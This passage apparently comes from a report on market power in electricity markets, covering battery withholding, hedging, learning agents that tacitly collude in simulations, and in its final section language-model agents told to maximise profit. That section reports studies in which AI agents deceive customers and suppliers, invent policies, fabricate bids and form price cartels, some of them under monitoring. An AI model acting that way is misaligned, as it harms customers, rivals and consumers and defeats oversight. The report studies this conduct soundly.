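| Battery and 1,000 MW of other plant | 132,000 | 150,000 |
| Same portfolio, 900 MW sold ahead | 24,000 | 15,000 |
| Same portfolio, 1,100 MW sold ahead | 0 | −15,000 |

With 900 MW sold ahead, the exposed quantity is 200 MW if the battery discharges and 100 MW if it holds, so discharging now earns more. Discharging becomes the more profitable choice once contracts exceed 600 MW. With 1,000 MW sold ahead, the portfolio has the same incentive as the standalone battery.

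Too many contracts can instead lead an owner to discharge when the energy would be worth more later. With 1,100 MW sold ahead, an owner that holds must cover the missing 100 MW at $150. It would therefore discharge now, when the energy's market value is only $120, even if that energy would be worth $140 in a later hour. Wolak's *An Empirical Analysis of the Impact of Hedge Contracts on Bidding Behavior* (2000) set out the original model of how contracts change a generator's most profitable price. With enough contracts, a generator has an incentive to push the price below its own marginal cost.

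Ordinary contracts produce both incentives, because they usually cover the same quantity in every hour of a month or longer. Xu, Sánchez Canales and colleagues (2025) point out in *Market power abuse in wholesale electricity markets* that a company's output varies from hour to hour, so it is nearly always over-hedged or under-hedged. A company that has sold 900 MW in advance might produce 700 MW at night, when it benefits from a low price, and 1,100 MW in the evening, when it may benefit from a high one. A controller with a correct portfolio objective would adjust to these changes automatically.

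Torrens Island seems to have gone through such a reversal. When Australia's competition authority approved AGL's purchase of the plant in 2007, the argument was that AGL mainly sold electricity to customers at fixed prices and so had no interest in a high wholesale price. But AGL could cover those customers with contracts from other generators, and it apparently left Torrens Island largely unhedged. Hesamzadeh and colleagues report that the plant appears to have become very highly hedged in 2010 and stopped withholding at times of high demand from 2011. Early on 28 June 2012, AGL raised the quantity the plant offered at the −$1,000 price floor from 160 MW to 540 MW, and the spot price fell from about $20 to below −$900 for two hours.

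### Whether firms will sell enough in advance

Contracts can restrain market power only if firms choose to sign them. Allaz and Vila's *Cournot Competition, Forward Markets and Efficiency* (1993) showed why two competing producers might sign them even though doing so leaves both worse off. A producer that sells in advance has less reason to restrict output later, so its rival expects more supply and produces less. Each producer wants this advantage, so both sell in advance and the price falls.

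In a simple version, two producers with no running costs face demand that is 150 MW at a price of zero and falls by 1 MW for every dollar of price. Without advance sales, each sells 50 MW at $50 and earns $2,500 an hour. With one round of advance sales, each sells 60 MW at $30 and earns $1,800 an hour. As the number of rounds grows, the price approaches the competitive level.

This mechanism requires a rival to know that the other producer has sold ahead, and Hesamzadeh and colleagues object that companies usually keep their contract positions secret. In their model with one dominant generator, traders can't see its position, so the generator takes the contract price as given. It then does best by selling either as much as possible in advance or as little as possible. If traders expect the generator to be fully hedged, they expect low spot prices and offer little for contracts, so it does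 better by staying unhedged. If they expect it to be unhedged, contract prices are high and it does better by selling ahead. So no single level of hedging can be both what traders expect and what the generator chooses, although such a level can exist when there are enough competitors.

In a simplified example, a 1,000 MW generator in South Australia earned an average of $38,629 an hour unhedged and $20,117 fully hedged at a contract price of $60. At $80, full hedging earned $40,117, making it the more profitable choice. The average spot price was $118 when the generator was unhedged and $39 when it was fully hedged. Consumers could therefore face very different prices from the same plant with the same objective, depending on a contract decision that, in Texas at least, a separate trading desk often makes.

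Another objection is that high spot prices may raise later contract prices, the possibility the AER raised in theory. Suppose the owner with 900 MW sold ahead holds its battery back for 200 hours in a quarter. It loses $9,000 an hour, or $1.8 million in total, and the quarter's average spot price rises by about $2.70. If it then sells 900 MW for the next quarter, each extra dollar in the contract price brings in almost $2 million. The strategy pays if buyers raise their offers by only about a third of the increase in the average spot price.

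Buyers have a reason to resist higher contract prices, because the value of a contract depends on future spot prices. Once the owner has sold the new contracts, withholding costs it money again, so buyers who knew its contract position would expect lower spot prices, but they usually don't know it. Economists Incorporated's *The Relationship between Spot and Forward Electric Power Prices*, a consultancy article, considers it very unlikely that generators would cut their advance sales to gain more from market power, because those sales steady their earnings and command a premium. That is a reason to expect generators to hedge, but they could still raise spot prices before the next round of contracts. A controller that maximises profit over a single day wouldn't find this strategy, because the reward comes months later, but the people who choose its settings could.

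### Rights that pay when prices separate

An owner can also profit from a price difference between two regions. In the divided market from the first section, 250 MW flowed from the north, where the price was $40, to the south, where it was $130. Southern buyers paid $32,500 an hour for this power and northern plants received $10,000. The remaining $22,500, which equals the price difference multiplied by the flow, is the settlement residue.

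In the NEM, AEMO auctions rights to future residues, starting three years ahead. The rights are useful to a company that generates in one region and serves customers in another, because they pay out when its customers' power costs more than its own generation earns. The AER found that companies active in the electricity market bought about 70% of the rights for 2025, which suggests that buyers used them mainly to hedge.

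But an owner with the same rights can also profit from filling the line. Suppose the standalone battery is in an importing region, and its owner has rights to half the residue on a 1,000 MW line. If the battery discharges, the line has spare capacity, the price is $120 in both regions and there is no residue. If the battery doesn't discharge, imports fill the line and the local price rises to $150 while the other region's price stays at $120. The residue is then $30,000, and the owner's half is $15,000, which is more than the $12,000 the battery would have earned by discharging.

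The incentive disappears if the owner has rights to less than 400 MW of the flow. It also weakens if the owner has to buy power for customers in the importing region, because it then pays the higher price itself. The AER says these rights can also encourage an owner to generate more in the cheaper region, which can help fill the line. A controller that maximises only the battery's market revenue would not account for the owner's rights or the cost of buying power for its customers.

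### Waiting for a better hour or for a higher price

As with the rebid in the first section, an offer alone doesn't show why a battery is withholding power. Suppose an auto-bidder offers the 100 MW at $1,000 and none of it sells. If its forecast price for the next hour is $160, even a standalone battery should wait. If the forecast is $90, a standalone battery should sell now, but the unhedged portfolio should still withhold the power.

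A battery with no influence on prices may also have good reason to ask for far more than the average price it expects. Suppose it has one MWh left and ten hours in which to sell it. Each hour has a 10% chance of a $1,000 price, and otherwise the price is zero. The average price is $100, but there is a 65% chance of at least one spike, so the expected value of holding the energy for a spike is $651, and the battery should refuse any lower price.

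*Economic Capacity Withholding Bounds of Competitive Energy Storage Bidders* (Qin, Lestas and Xu, 2024) proves that a competitive battery's offers can rise without limit as the range of possible prices widens, even if the average forecast stays the same. A price cap limits these offers, but over a long enough period the limit approaches the cap itself. Australia's $23,200 cap would therefore rule out very few offers.

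Qin and colleagues also found that this type of withholding can lower the total cost of running the system, because it saves energy for times of scarcity. They call storage "an honest player", but they assumed that the battery had no market power. Their result shows that high offers are not necessarily an exercise of market power, but it doesn't establish whether a particular battery's offers are.

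Researchers have interpreted high-priced battery offers in California differently. In 2024, batteries' average offers to sell were $230/MWh above the day-ahead price, up from $145 in 2023. *Comparative Withholding Behavior Analysis of Historical Energy Storage Bids in California* (Ma, Zheng et al., 2025) compares real offers with the best ones a price-taking battery could have made with perfect knowledge of later prices. It concludes that the real offers mainly served to keep batteries out of the market at certain times, and were higher than future opportunities justified.

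Ma and colleagues acknowledge that perfect knowledge is a demanding benchmark. On one August day, batteries supplied little during a price spike at about 4 or 5 pm, then discharged more than 2,500 MW in the evening, when the price was around $100. For the batteries alone, this looks like a costly forecasting mistake. Supplying little during the spike could also have helped owners with other plants, but the published data combine all the batteries and don't show who owned each one.

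*Battery Bidding under Price Uncertainty in Wholesale Electricity Markets* (Yinjun-Wang and Udell, 2026) instead simulates a battery whose operator can't influence prices or know them in advance. When the battery began the evening a quarter full, increasing price uncertainty by half raised the value of another stored MWh from $68 to $85. When it began full, the value fell from $43 to $38, because it already had enough energy for the best hours. A cautious bidding strategy offered part of the energy at moderate prices to secure some income and another part at very high prices in case of a spike. This pattern can look like withholding, but the simulation doesn't show how much of California's $230 gap it explains.

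To tell whether a battery was held back to raise the price or to wait for a better hour, an investigator would need to know what other plants, contracts and rights to price differences its owner held. These show whether the owner could gain from a higher price. The investigator would also need the battery's charge level and the full range of prices in the software's forecast to work out what a battery without market power should have offered. The software would have to save that forecast before bidding, because an owner could later justify almost any offer by choosing a wide enough range. The investigator could then repeat the software's calculation on the assumption that the battery's offer does not affect the price. If the result is still to hold the charge, waiting for a better hour is enough to explain the offer. If the result is now to discharge, the original decision depended on the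 battery's effect on the price.

Without these records, an investigator can look for a pattern over many hours. Xu and colleagues estimated when each of 40 German coal, lignite and gas units would have run if its owner had taken prices as given. They then calculated the owner's potential hourly gain from raising or lowering the price, and checked whether the unit's unexplained behaviour followed that gain. From 2019 to 2024, each extra euro of profit from withholding a megawatt raised the probability of withholding by about 1%. When the owner benefited from a low price, each extra euro raised the probability of running a unit at a loss by 0.3%.

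This test depends on good estimates of costs and contract positions, and many contracts are secret. It would be harder to apply to batteries, because their costs are mostly opportunity costs. The owner of a portfolio may also have an innocent reason to hold a battery back, such as keeping it in reserve in case another of its plants fails. The AER had to consider this when it compared standalone and portfolio batteries.

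## What learning agents do in simulated markets

The calculations in the previous section assumed that a controller knows how its offers move the price. Software that learns by trial and error starts without this knowledge, and its designer may never have thought about withholding. To find out what such software learns, researchers have built simulated markets in which several learning programs, or agents, each bid for one company. Each agent's reward is usually its company's profit alone. Prices in these markets often settle above the competitive level. Researchers disagree about the cause, which affects how likely the same outcome is in a real market.

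### Earlier simulations

Nanduri and Das published a reinforcement-learning model of market power in electricity auctions in 2007. A later simulation used 2018 data for the United Kingdom and gave a learning bidder control of different shares of the country's generating capacity. Prices rose by about 25% once a company, or a group acting as one, controlled more than about 11% of capacity. They rose exponentially when that share exceeded about 35%. A price cap of roughly twice the average market price greatly weakened the effect, but a cap that low would also remove much of the scarcity income meant to attract new plants. The thresholds would differ in a country with different plants or demand patterns.

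*Making the most of short-term flexibility in the balancing market* (Poplavskaya, Lago and colleagues, 2021) simulated the two stages of European balancing markets. Grid operators first pay companies to keep capacity ready, then pay for energy when they need it. New EU rules opened the energy stage to companies that had sold no capacity in the first stage. In the simulation, these extra bidders lowered energy costs even when a few companies dominated the market. But the agents then expected less profit from energy and bid more strategically for capacity payments, so some of the cost moved to the capacity stage.

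In 2020, Emilio Calvano and three co-authors ran the best-known experiment on collusion between algorithms. Two programs set prices for competing products in a market unrelated to electricity. Each program chose from 15 prices and remembered only the two prices from the previous period (Frick, 2026, *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*). The programs couldn't communicate and had no instruction to collude, but they consistently learned to charge more than the competitive price. They also learned to punish a rival that cut its price.

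Many later studies measure their results with the same index:

Δ = (π − πᴺ) / (πᴹ − πᴺ)

Here π is the average profit and πᴹ is the profit the companies would make if they acted as a monopoly. πᴺ is the profit in a Nash equilibrium, where no company can gain by changing only its own price. If the equilibrium profit is $100, the monopoly profit is $200 and the programs earn $130, the index is 0.3.

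Some studies define the index's zero differently, which can make ordinary market power look like collusion. *Tacit algorithmic collusion in deep reinforcement learning guided price competition* (2024) simulated two charging hubs for electric vehicles and found a median index of 0.45. Zero there is the profit from selling at cost, so two hubs that don't collude could score above zero because drivers have few alternatives.

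### Four generators on a small grid

In *AI agents in Algorithmic Electricity Markets*, Seredyński and Tsaousoglou (2026) looked for tacit collusion in a simulated market with four generators and a grid of seven connection points, each with its own price. They adapted the market from one that earlier researchers had designed so that strong collusion could arise. That makes it a sensible place to look for collusion, but results from it can't be used to estimate how common collusion would be elsewhere.

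The simulations cover 18 settings, which combine three levels of demand, three levels of cost difference between generators, and grids with and without line limits. The four generators can produce 157 MW in total, and demand is 66, 85 or 96 MW. Without line limits, no generator is pivotal, because the other three can always meet demand. Line limits can make a generator pivotal for the area around it. Marginal costs are €20 per MWh for all four generators in one version, and range from €1 to €40 in the version with the largest differences.

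Each agent learns one number, the slope of its offer curve. The software divides the plant's capacity into 12 equal blocks and calculates an offer for each:

offer = marginal cost + slope × m

Here m is the position of the block's midpoint within the plant's capacity, on a scale from 0 to 1. With a cost of €20 and a slope of 240, the first block's offer is €30 and the last block's is €250. With a slope of zero, the plant offers everything at cost. The agent always offers every block, so it can't withhold capacity physically, but it can withhold economically by choosing a steep slope, up to 4,000, that makes most of its capacity very expensive.

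After each round, an agent sees its own sales and profit, and the price at every point on the grid. It doesn't see its rivals' offers or profits, and it has no information about the layout of the grid. It chooses its next slope using a record of its recent rounds.

Each agent has two neural networks: a critic, which estimates how much profit a slope will bring over time, and an actor, which chooses the slope. Training improves the critic's estimates by comparing them with actual profits, and shifts the actor towards slopes with higher estimated profit. Random noise makes the agents try different offers. Each setting runs for 100,000 market rounds, and the noise fades over the first 90,000, so the last 10,000 show what the agents do once they stop experimenting.

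During training, the critics could use joint market data that competing companies wouldn't normally share. The actors used only their own records and didn't communicate when bidding. This setup still differs considerably from four companies training their software separately.

Without line limits, prices were generally only modestly above what offers at cost would have produced, with no clear pattern across settings. With line limits, markups were much higher, and they increased with demand and with the similarity of the plants' costs. This fits the theory of the best markup in the previous section, since a full line prevents some rivals from responding to a higher price, which allows high markups without collusion.

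### Three tests for tacit collusion

To separate collusion from ordinary market power, Seredyński and Tsaousoglou studied three settings more closely, all with line limits. They looked for settings where prices were stable enough to show a disturbance, offers were below the maximum slope, and at least one generator could raise its immediate profit by changing only its own offers. Because they chose the most suspicious cases, the share that passed the tests does not show how often collusion occurs.

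In the punishment test, the researchers took over one generator and, in each round, had it make the offer that would be most profitable if its rivals repeated their latest offers. The rivals kept using the strategies they had learned. If they are colluding, they should lower their own offers for a while, which reduces that generator's profit, and then return to their earlier offers.

The shortsight test retrains the agents with very little memory and a discount factor so low that they optimise almost entirely for immediate profit. Collusion should then be harder to learn, because an agent can neither detect a deviation nor gain much from deterring the next one.

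In the third test, each generator in turn switches to the offer that maximises its immediate profit, and the process repeats until the market approaches a Nash equilibrium. If the original outcome was collusive, the first generators to switch should earn more at first and later earn less than before they switched.

| Setting, all with line limits | Punishment | With little memory or foresight | Profit after switching | Better explanation |
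|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low demand, large cost differences | All three rivals respond | Punishment disappears | Rises at first, then generally falls below the original level | Tacit collusion, helped by market power |
| Low demand, medium cost differences | Two rivals respond strongly, one barely | Punishment disappears | Rises at first, then falls below the original level for all | Tacit collusion, helped by market power |
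| Medium demand, large cost differences | No clear response | Still no punishment | No such pattern | Market power alone |

In the second setting, the generator that barely responded still benefited from the punishment. Seredyński and Tsaousoglou suggest that the other two had enough competitive capacity to punish the deviator by themselves, so the third could leave them to bear the cost.

In the shortsight test, agents with little memory or foresight didn't reliably make lower offers, which the researchers had not expected. Some slopes fell, others rose, and in the medium-demand setting they hardly changed. Seredyński and Tsaousoglou attribute this to the grid, which still gave some generators market power in every round. Eschenbaum and Greber (2026) show a similar effect in a theoretical model in *Market Power and Platform Design in Decentralized Electricity Trading*. Households with solar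 panels and batteries trade on a platform where the price falls as exports rise. Households that take this into account export less and use their batteries less than households that treat the price as given.

The disappearance of punishment is weaker evidence than it appears, because software with almost no record of earlier rounds can hardly react to them. The punishment test can also mislead. A generator that loses sales to a cheaper rival may lower its offers because that is now its most profitable choice, as it would in a competitive market. Knowing whether generators gave up profit by lowering their offers would help show whether they were enforcing high prices.

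The third test shows that a generator could have gained by changing its offers and didn't, but not why. The software may have learned that rivals would retaliate, or it may have failed to discover the gain.

### Strategy or failure to learn

Much of this dispute concerns Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning that the 2020 experiment also used. The software keeps a table with a value for each action in each situation. After every round it updates one entry:

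Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) × Q(s, a) + α × [π + δ × max Q(s′, a′)]

Here, s is the situation, a the action, π the profit just earned and δ the discount factor. The last term is the highest value in the table for the new situation, s′. The learning rate, α, sets how much one result changes the entry. The software usually picks the action with the highest value, but sometimes it explores by trying one at random.

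Suppose two battery owners use learning programs that can each make a high or a low offer. If both offer high, each earns $100 per round. If only one offers low, it earns $150 and the other earns $20. If both offer low, each earns $60. In a version without memory or foresight, both programs currently offer high, and each estimates that a high offer earns $100. Each estimates that a low offer earns only $60, because it last tried one when the other program was also offering low.

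Undercutting would now earn $150, but the program can only learn this by trying it. With a learning rate of 0.1, the first try raises the value of a low offer from $60 to $69, and it takes six tries to get past $100. If the program explores in 1% of rounds and chooses between the two offers at random when it does, it makes a low offer about once in 200 rounds. Six tries would take about 1,200 rounds, compared with 120 at an exploration rate of 10%. If exploration fades out sooner, both programs keep their high offers indefinitely because neither has learned that undercutting earns more, even though neither would punish the other for it.

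In their paper *Artificial Intelligence*, Abada and Lambin (2020) simulated a market in which a few companies each operate batteries for many households, using algorithms that learn only from past market prices and their own payoffs. The algorithms quickly reached outcomes that looked collusive. Abada and Lambin showed that imperfect exploration could explain this without any sophisticated strategy.

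In *Collusion by mistake*, Abada, Lambin and Tchakarov (2024) simulated a market where companies choose quantities, and reduced the algorithms' exploration during training to a final rate of 0.1%, 1% or 10%. More thorough exploration led to less cooperation. In a simplified model without memory, they found that algorithms do not learn to cooperate if they explore at a constant rate forever. If exploration decreases too quickly, the algorithms may never learn to compete.

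*Learning to Charge More* (Chica, Guo and Lerman, 2025) proves that two or more companies using Q-learning can become stuck at a high price even if every value in their tables starts at zero. If they all happen to choose the high price throughout the exploration phase, each records a profit from it and still values every other price at zero, so they keep choosing it. The paper calculates a minimum probability for this outcome that is above zero. The same proof applies to the competitive price, so chance during exploration can decide which price the companies end up with.

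In a later paper, *Algorithmic collusion* (2023), Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues distinguished genuine collusion, in which programs keep prices high through rewards and punishments, from spurious collusion, in which prices stay high because the software has failed to find a profitable price cut. They noted that learning algorithms sometimes reach high prices even in markets designed to make collusion impossible. High prices in a simulation therefore do not by themselves show that the programs have learned a collusive strategy.

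There is also evidence of genuine collusion. The most successful programs in Werner's *Algorithmic and Human Collusion* (2025) learned a rule called win-stay, lose-shift, which keeps an action after a good result and changes it after a bad one. They also learned to punish price cuts, which insufficient exploration alone wouldn't explain.

Frick found both kinds of behaviour in 100 simulations with a more advanced algorithm, soft actor-critic. After 50,000 periods, the average collusion index was about 0.3. Frick then made one program cut its price for a single period, to the level that would maximise its immediate profit. In 36% of these tests, its rival's response cost it more than it had gained from the cut. In the rest, the cut raised its profit by no more than 1%. A different algorithm reached an index above 0.8 in around 5,000 periods by charging high prices whatever its rival did.

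Better software might weaken collusion by finding profitable price cuts that simpler programs miss, but the evidence is mixed. Abada and colleagues found that actor-critic programs, which they considered more sophisticated, stopped cooperating and consistently earned more than Q-learning rivals, so a company would have good reason to replace its simple program. They suggest that if competitors all keep using overly simple software, this choice could itself be a sign of tacit collusion. But Frick and Seredyński and Tsaousoglou also used actor-critic methods and found signs of punishment. The studies used different markets and training methods, so the type of algorithm alone doesn't determine the result.

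### Simulations that end close to equilibrium

*A Dual-Positive Monotone Parameterization for Multi-Segment Bids and a Validity Assessment Framework* (Xu, Jing and Pan, 2026) simulates ten generators on a grid with 39 connection points. The agents chose the prices and quantities in a ten-step offer. Early in training, prices and profits fell as the agents adjusted to one another, and the average price then settled at about $46 to $47 per MWh.

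To check the result, the researchers froze nine agents and retrained the tenth to see whether it could earn more, repeating this for each generator. Six gained nothing, the largest gain was 1.27%, and the average was about 0.20%. The market had therefore come close to a Nash equilibrium. In Seredyński and Tsaousoglou's selected settings, by contrast, at least one generator could still gain by changing its offers.

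A low figure in this test doesn't guarantee competitive prices. Companies can have market power in a Nash equilibrium, as the portfolio owner in the previous section did. If the frozen agents react to past prices, their retaliation could also make deviating unprofitable. The early fall in prices is some evidence against collusion, but this test alone cannot rule it out.

Xu, Jing and Pan also showed that the way a neural network's output is corrected into a valid offer can lead to high offers. The raw output may be invalid because prices have to increase from one step to the next and stay below the cap. Programmers often correct it by sorting the prices or cutting off invalid values. When the researchers trained one agent against rivals with fixed offers, these corrections distorted its learning. Large parts of its offer curve moved close to the price cap, and its profit stayed about 31%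 below the best possible. With their own method, the gap was 3.26%. Someone who saw only the offers could have mistaken this programming fault for deliberate withholding.

They criticise simulations that reduce an offer to one number. Seredyński and Tsaousoglou, whose simulation does this, had already argued that the restriction makes collusion harder to find, so their finding of collusion should also hold for more flexible offers. That doesn't necessarily follow, because an agent with more options could still copy the simple offers, but it might also discover better ways to undercut its rivals and never settle on the collusive outcome.

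*A Reinforcement Learning-based Transmission Expansion Framework Considering Strategic Bidding in Electricity Markets* (2026) also reports offers close to a Nash equilibrium. Its agents bid on a grid with line limits and, like those of Seredyński and Tsaousoglou, were trained using information from the whole market. So neither congestion nor this kind of training leads to collusion in every simulation.

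Results also depend on the training settings researchers choose. Gonzalez-Ruiz, Rodriguez-Pardo and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing long-term electricity market design for ambitious decarbonization targets*, describe an earlier study in which agents earned more than the equilibrium profit when the researcher raised the discount factor. For their own model of investment in Italian power plants, they searched extensively for settings that gave results consistent with competition. This is reasonable for a model meant to compare policies under competition, but it means the model's competitive prices aren't evidence that learning software competes. Seredyński and Tsaousoglou's results call for the same caution because they chose a market with strong collusive equilibria.

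*Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating* (2026) found hardly any collusion between simple programs without memory when they rarely updated their prices at the same time. The collusion index rose again at high exploration rates, but only because random choices included more high prices. Owners in Australia rebid at different times, which might make this kind of collusion less likely, although all their offers enter the same five-minute auction.

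### Training time and changing markets

Critics have long objected that these programs learn too slowly for a real market. The 2020 experiment needed about a million periods, because Q-learning updates its 3,375 table entries one at a time. Frick's algorithm uses each result to adjust its estimates for nearby prices too, and needed about 50,000 periods. The time this would take in practice depends on how often the market sets a price.

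| Simulation | Rounds | With hourly prices | With five-minute prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 2020 pricing experiment | About 1,000,000 | 114 years | 9.5 years |
| Seredyński and Tsaousoglou | 100,000 | 11 years | 347 days |
| Frick | 50,000 | 6 years | 174 days |

Australia's five-minute prices therefore weaken this objection considerably. But the table assumes that nothing else changes during those years or months. Demand, costs and the grid stayed fixed within each of Seredyński and Tsaousoglou's settings, and demand was also predictable in Frick's simulation. If the price falls in such a market, a rival must have changed its offer. In a real market, the price may have fallen because the wind picked up or a line came back into service, so software could easily punish a rival that hadn't changed its offer. Australia publishes individual bids, which would help the software identify a deviator,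 but only after the trading day had ended.

Exploration is also expensive with real plants. Seredyński and Tsaousoglou's agents made random offers for their first 4,000 rounds, or about two weeks of five-minute trading. A company would more likely train its software in a simulator and then connect it to the market. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025), a review, describes a study in which collusion broke down when programs moved from their training environment to the market. The programs had learned to cooperate with particular opponents and then faced different ones.

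A company may instead let its software keep learning after it starts trading. *Equilibrium stability as a driver of cooperation among Q-learners* (2026) points out that with constant exploration, programs no longer settle permanently on one set of strategies. The harm to consumers then depends on how long periods of high prices last while the programs keep exploring. A simulation that ends exploration before measuring the price can't show this.

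Most of these simulated markets have only two to four companies, although the ten-generator simulation shows that larger ones are possible. When a transmission line is full, a real market with many owners may also have only a few effective competitors behind it. The usual assumption that all agents run the same algorithm may have some basis in practice, since *Shared Bidding Algorithms and Competition* studies competing Australian batteries that use the same provider's bidding software. But the simulated programs differ from the forecast-and-optimise products that most suppliers describe, and the 2025 review found little evidence that companies widely use Q-learning for pricing.

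### Intervening while the software learns

If high prices come from what programs experienced during training, a regulator might lower them by changing that experience. *Algorithms in Power Markets*, an early summary of Abada and Lambin's battery research, reports that they first tried adding a player that aimed to maximise the benefit to society. To their surprise, this had no significant effect on the other players' collusive behaviour.

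One possible reason is that companies sell less when they expect someone else to sell more. In the previous section's example of two producers without running costs, each sold 50 MW at a price of $50. If a public company added 30 MW and the two producers didn't react, the price would fall to $20. But each producer would then earn more by cutting its sales to 40 MW, so the price would fall only to $40.

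Abada and Lambin got better results by giving a market participant the task of disciplining the algorithms while they were still learning, which taught them to avoid collusive behaviour. They suggest that the grid operator or another regulated company could take this role. Prices also became more competitive when each small generator had its own independent algorithm. Using separate algorithms would conflict with the common practice of letting one optimiser manage many batteries, which can spread the cost of forecasting and trading over more owners.

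Zhang (2023), in *Combatting Collusion Between Reinforcement Learning Agents in Electricity Markets*, tested several interventions, partly in Abada and Lambin's model. Adding a player that maximised social welfare again failed to bring the desired improvement, as did limiting battery size and output. Suitable taxes, or a scheme of rewards and punishments, did improve welfare. These change the profit from each action, so they can work even if the software explores well and has correctly learned that withholding is profitable.

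A designer could also change how the software explores. According to *Cycles and collusion in congestion games under Q-learning* (2025), Abada and Lambin used the set-up of the 2020 pricing experiment but had the programs explore by trying the Nash equilibrium action instead of a random one, and collusion disappeared. But the designer has to know that action in advance. It is easy to calculate in a small simulated market, but much harder for a battery whose best offer depends on uncertain future prices and on its rivals.

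All these interventions require the regulator, or someone acting for it, to take part while the software is learning. If a company trains its software privately on historical data, a grid operator's offers in the live market come too late to influence it. The regulator would need to access the company's simulator or prescribe part of the training. Abada and Lambin acknowledge that their proposals may be difficult to implement.

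## What language models do when told to maximise profit

The agents in the previous section learned to bid over thousands of market rounds. A language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text to write and to answer questions, can bid without that practice. Its owner describes the market, states an aim and asks for an offer. The model already has general knowledge of pricing, cartels and competition law, and it can explain its choices, though not always accurately.

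*Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) describes a typical set-up, in which different language models run four companies in a market. The instructions tell each model to maximise its long-run profit, and give the number of companies, the unit cost and the permitted price range. They don't mention undercutting or coordination. In every period, each model receives a table of the last 20 periods, sets a price, and writes two notes of up to 40 words, one on its plan and one on what it has learned. The table and the notes are its only memory.

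The battery formula in the second section allows only charging, discharging and waiting. A language model may also have an email account and a web browser, and a one-sentence instruction to maximise profit doesn't specify which uses of them are acceptable.

### A simulated year in business

Eugene Soltes and Harper Jung of Harvard Business School tested what models do with this freedom, working with Andon Labs, a company that tests AI models in business settings. According to the Harvard Gazette's *Single-minded pursuit of profit can get firms in trouble*, 20 commercial models each ran a simulated vending machine business for a year. They included Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek v3.2, though newer models have since overtaken all three. The agents' instructions were to maximise profit, and neither encouraged nor prohibited illegal or unethical conduct.

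Each agent started with $500 and a small stock of snacks and drinks. It had to find suppliers, negotiate with them, set prices and handle complaints. Some agents worked alone, while others shared a market with three rivals and could email them.

Some agents refused refunds by describing defects as normal variation, or invented company policies to avoid accepting returns. Others agreed prices with competitors. Three agents formed a cartel they named the Bay Street Triumvirate, which collapsed when one member discovered that another was charging less than the agreed price. This was open collusion by email, unlike the tacit collusion in the previous section.

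The Gazette doesn't report how often each kind of misconduct occurred or compare the profit instruction with a different one. Its account shows that a plain profit aim can lead to misconduct, but not how often an owner should expect it.

The agents also paid $2 a day to operate, plus a fee for the text they processed, so careful thought cost them money. Soltes said the agents went from weighing refund requests to dismissing most of them, often without review. A power company that charged its auto-bidder for computing time could create a similar problem, because the software would save money if it didn't check whether the stated reason for a rebid was true.

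### Differences between models, rivals and circumstances

Andon Labs has run similar tests on newer models, telling them to do whatever it takes to maximise their bank balance after a year. Its *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8 joined price cartels less than earlier Claude models and showed none of their deception, but also earned less. *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that this improvement did not last in Claude Fable 5, which lied to a supplier about a lower quote from a competing distributor. It also planned to make a rival dependent on it for supplies so that it could dictate the rival's prices. In a separate business simulation, it formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs.

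Claude Opus 5 set a record average final balance of $11,182 while fabricating supplier bids, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026). But high profits don't require every kind of misconduct. In an earlier contest, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 refunded every customer with a faulty item and still earned more than Claude Opus 4.7, which refunded nobody, though GPT-5.5 did take part in price cartels. Models also differ in business skill, so we can't tell from their balances how much any of them gained from misconduct.

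A model's conduct can also depend on its rivals. *CoffeeBench* (2026) simulates an economy of two coffee farmers, two roasters and two retailers for 90 days. It gives both roasters the same revenue target and changes the model running one of them. Whether misconduct occurred depended on both the model that proposed it and the model that received the proposal. Testing one company's controller against a fixed opponent could therefore miss what happens when a competitor changes its software.

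Losses may also affect how an agent behaves. In *Claude Coke*, Hollbeck, Peters and colleagues (2026) had agents run small businesses in a simulated economy, and many went bankrupt. They report that financial pressure can change which tools an agent chooses and how often, and that the available ways to relieve it were often harmful, such as activity on the dark web. Last week's losses have no effect on today's best schedule in the battery formula, but a language model that is given its account balance might respond to them anyway.

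### How wording changes prices

Pricing experiments give more precise results because researchers can calculate the competitive and monopoly prices in advance. In 2024, Fish and colleagues found that GPT-4 models with written notes could tacitly collude when told only to maximise profit. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) extends that work to a small reasoning model, which writes out its thinking before it answers.

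Two copies of the model, a seven-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, sold competing products that cost $1 each to make. The copies couldn't communicate. The competitive price was $1.47 and the monopoly price was about $1.93. The researchers set both starting prices within five cents of the competitive price, ran the market for 300 periods and repeated each test 20 times. The table uses the collusion index from the previous section, where 0 is the competitive profit and 1 is the monopoly profit.

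| Instruction | Average price ($) | Collusion index |
|---|---|---|
| Maximise profit | 1.67 | 0.44 |
| Maximise profit, with explicit encouragement to collude | 1.78 | 0.61 |
| Maximise profit, with a warning that behaviour will be monitored | 1.62 | 0.28 |
| Maximise profit and avoid collusion | 1.90 | 0.19 |
| Maximise profit and avoid collusion, with a definition of a cartel | 2.07 | 0.01 |
| Minimise price | 1.32 | −0.64 |
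| Maximise profit, presented as a symbolic maths problem | 2.83 | −1.31 |

The instruction to avoid collusion lowered the index but raised the price. The model charged so much that it lost sales, which left both the companies and their customers worse off than when the model was told only to maximise profit. A regulator that looked only at profits would have thought the instruction had worked.

The paper claims that collusion persists even when the instructions prohibit it, but this result is weak evidence for that. The 95% confidence interval for the index runs from about −0.1 to 0.5, so the profits could be competitive. The high prices may also be mistakes, and the researchers suggest that the extra text made the model less rational. Similar instructions reduced collusion more in OpenAI's GPT-5.4, so an owner can't assume that a sentence that works with one model will work with another.

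Such mistakes could do more harm in electricity markets. In this experiment, customers could buy the rival product or nothing, so a company that charged too much lost money. A pivotal electricity supplier whose customers barely react to price would still sell some of its power, so an accidental overcharge could be very profitable.

When another copy of the model acted as a warden and fined the companies, the index fell only from 0.44 to 0.39. According to the paper, Syrnikov and colleagues (2026) found a larger improvement in a game where companies choose quantities instead of prices, which is closer to withholding electricity. Profits stayed above the competitive level in both experiments.

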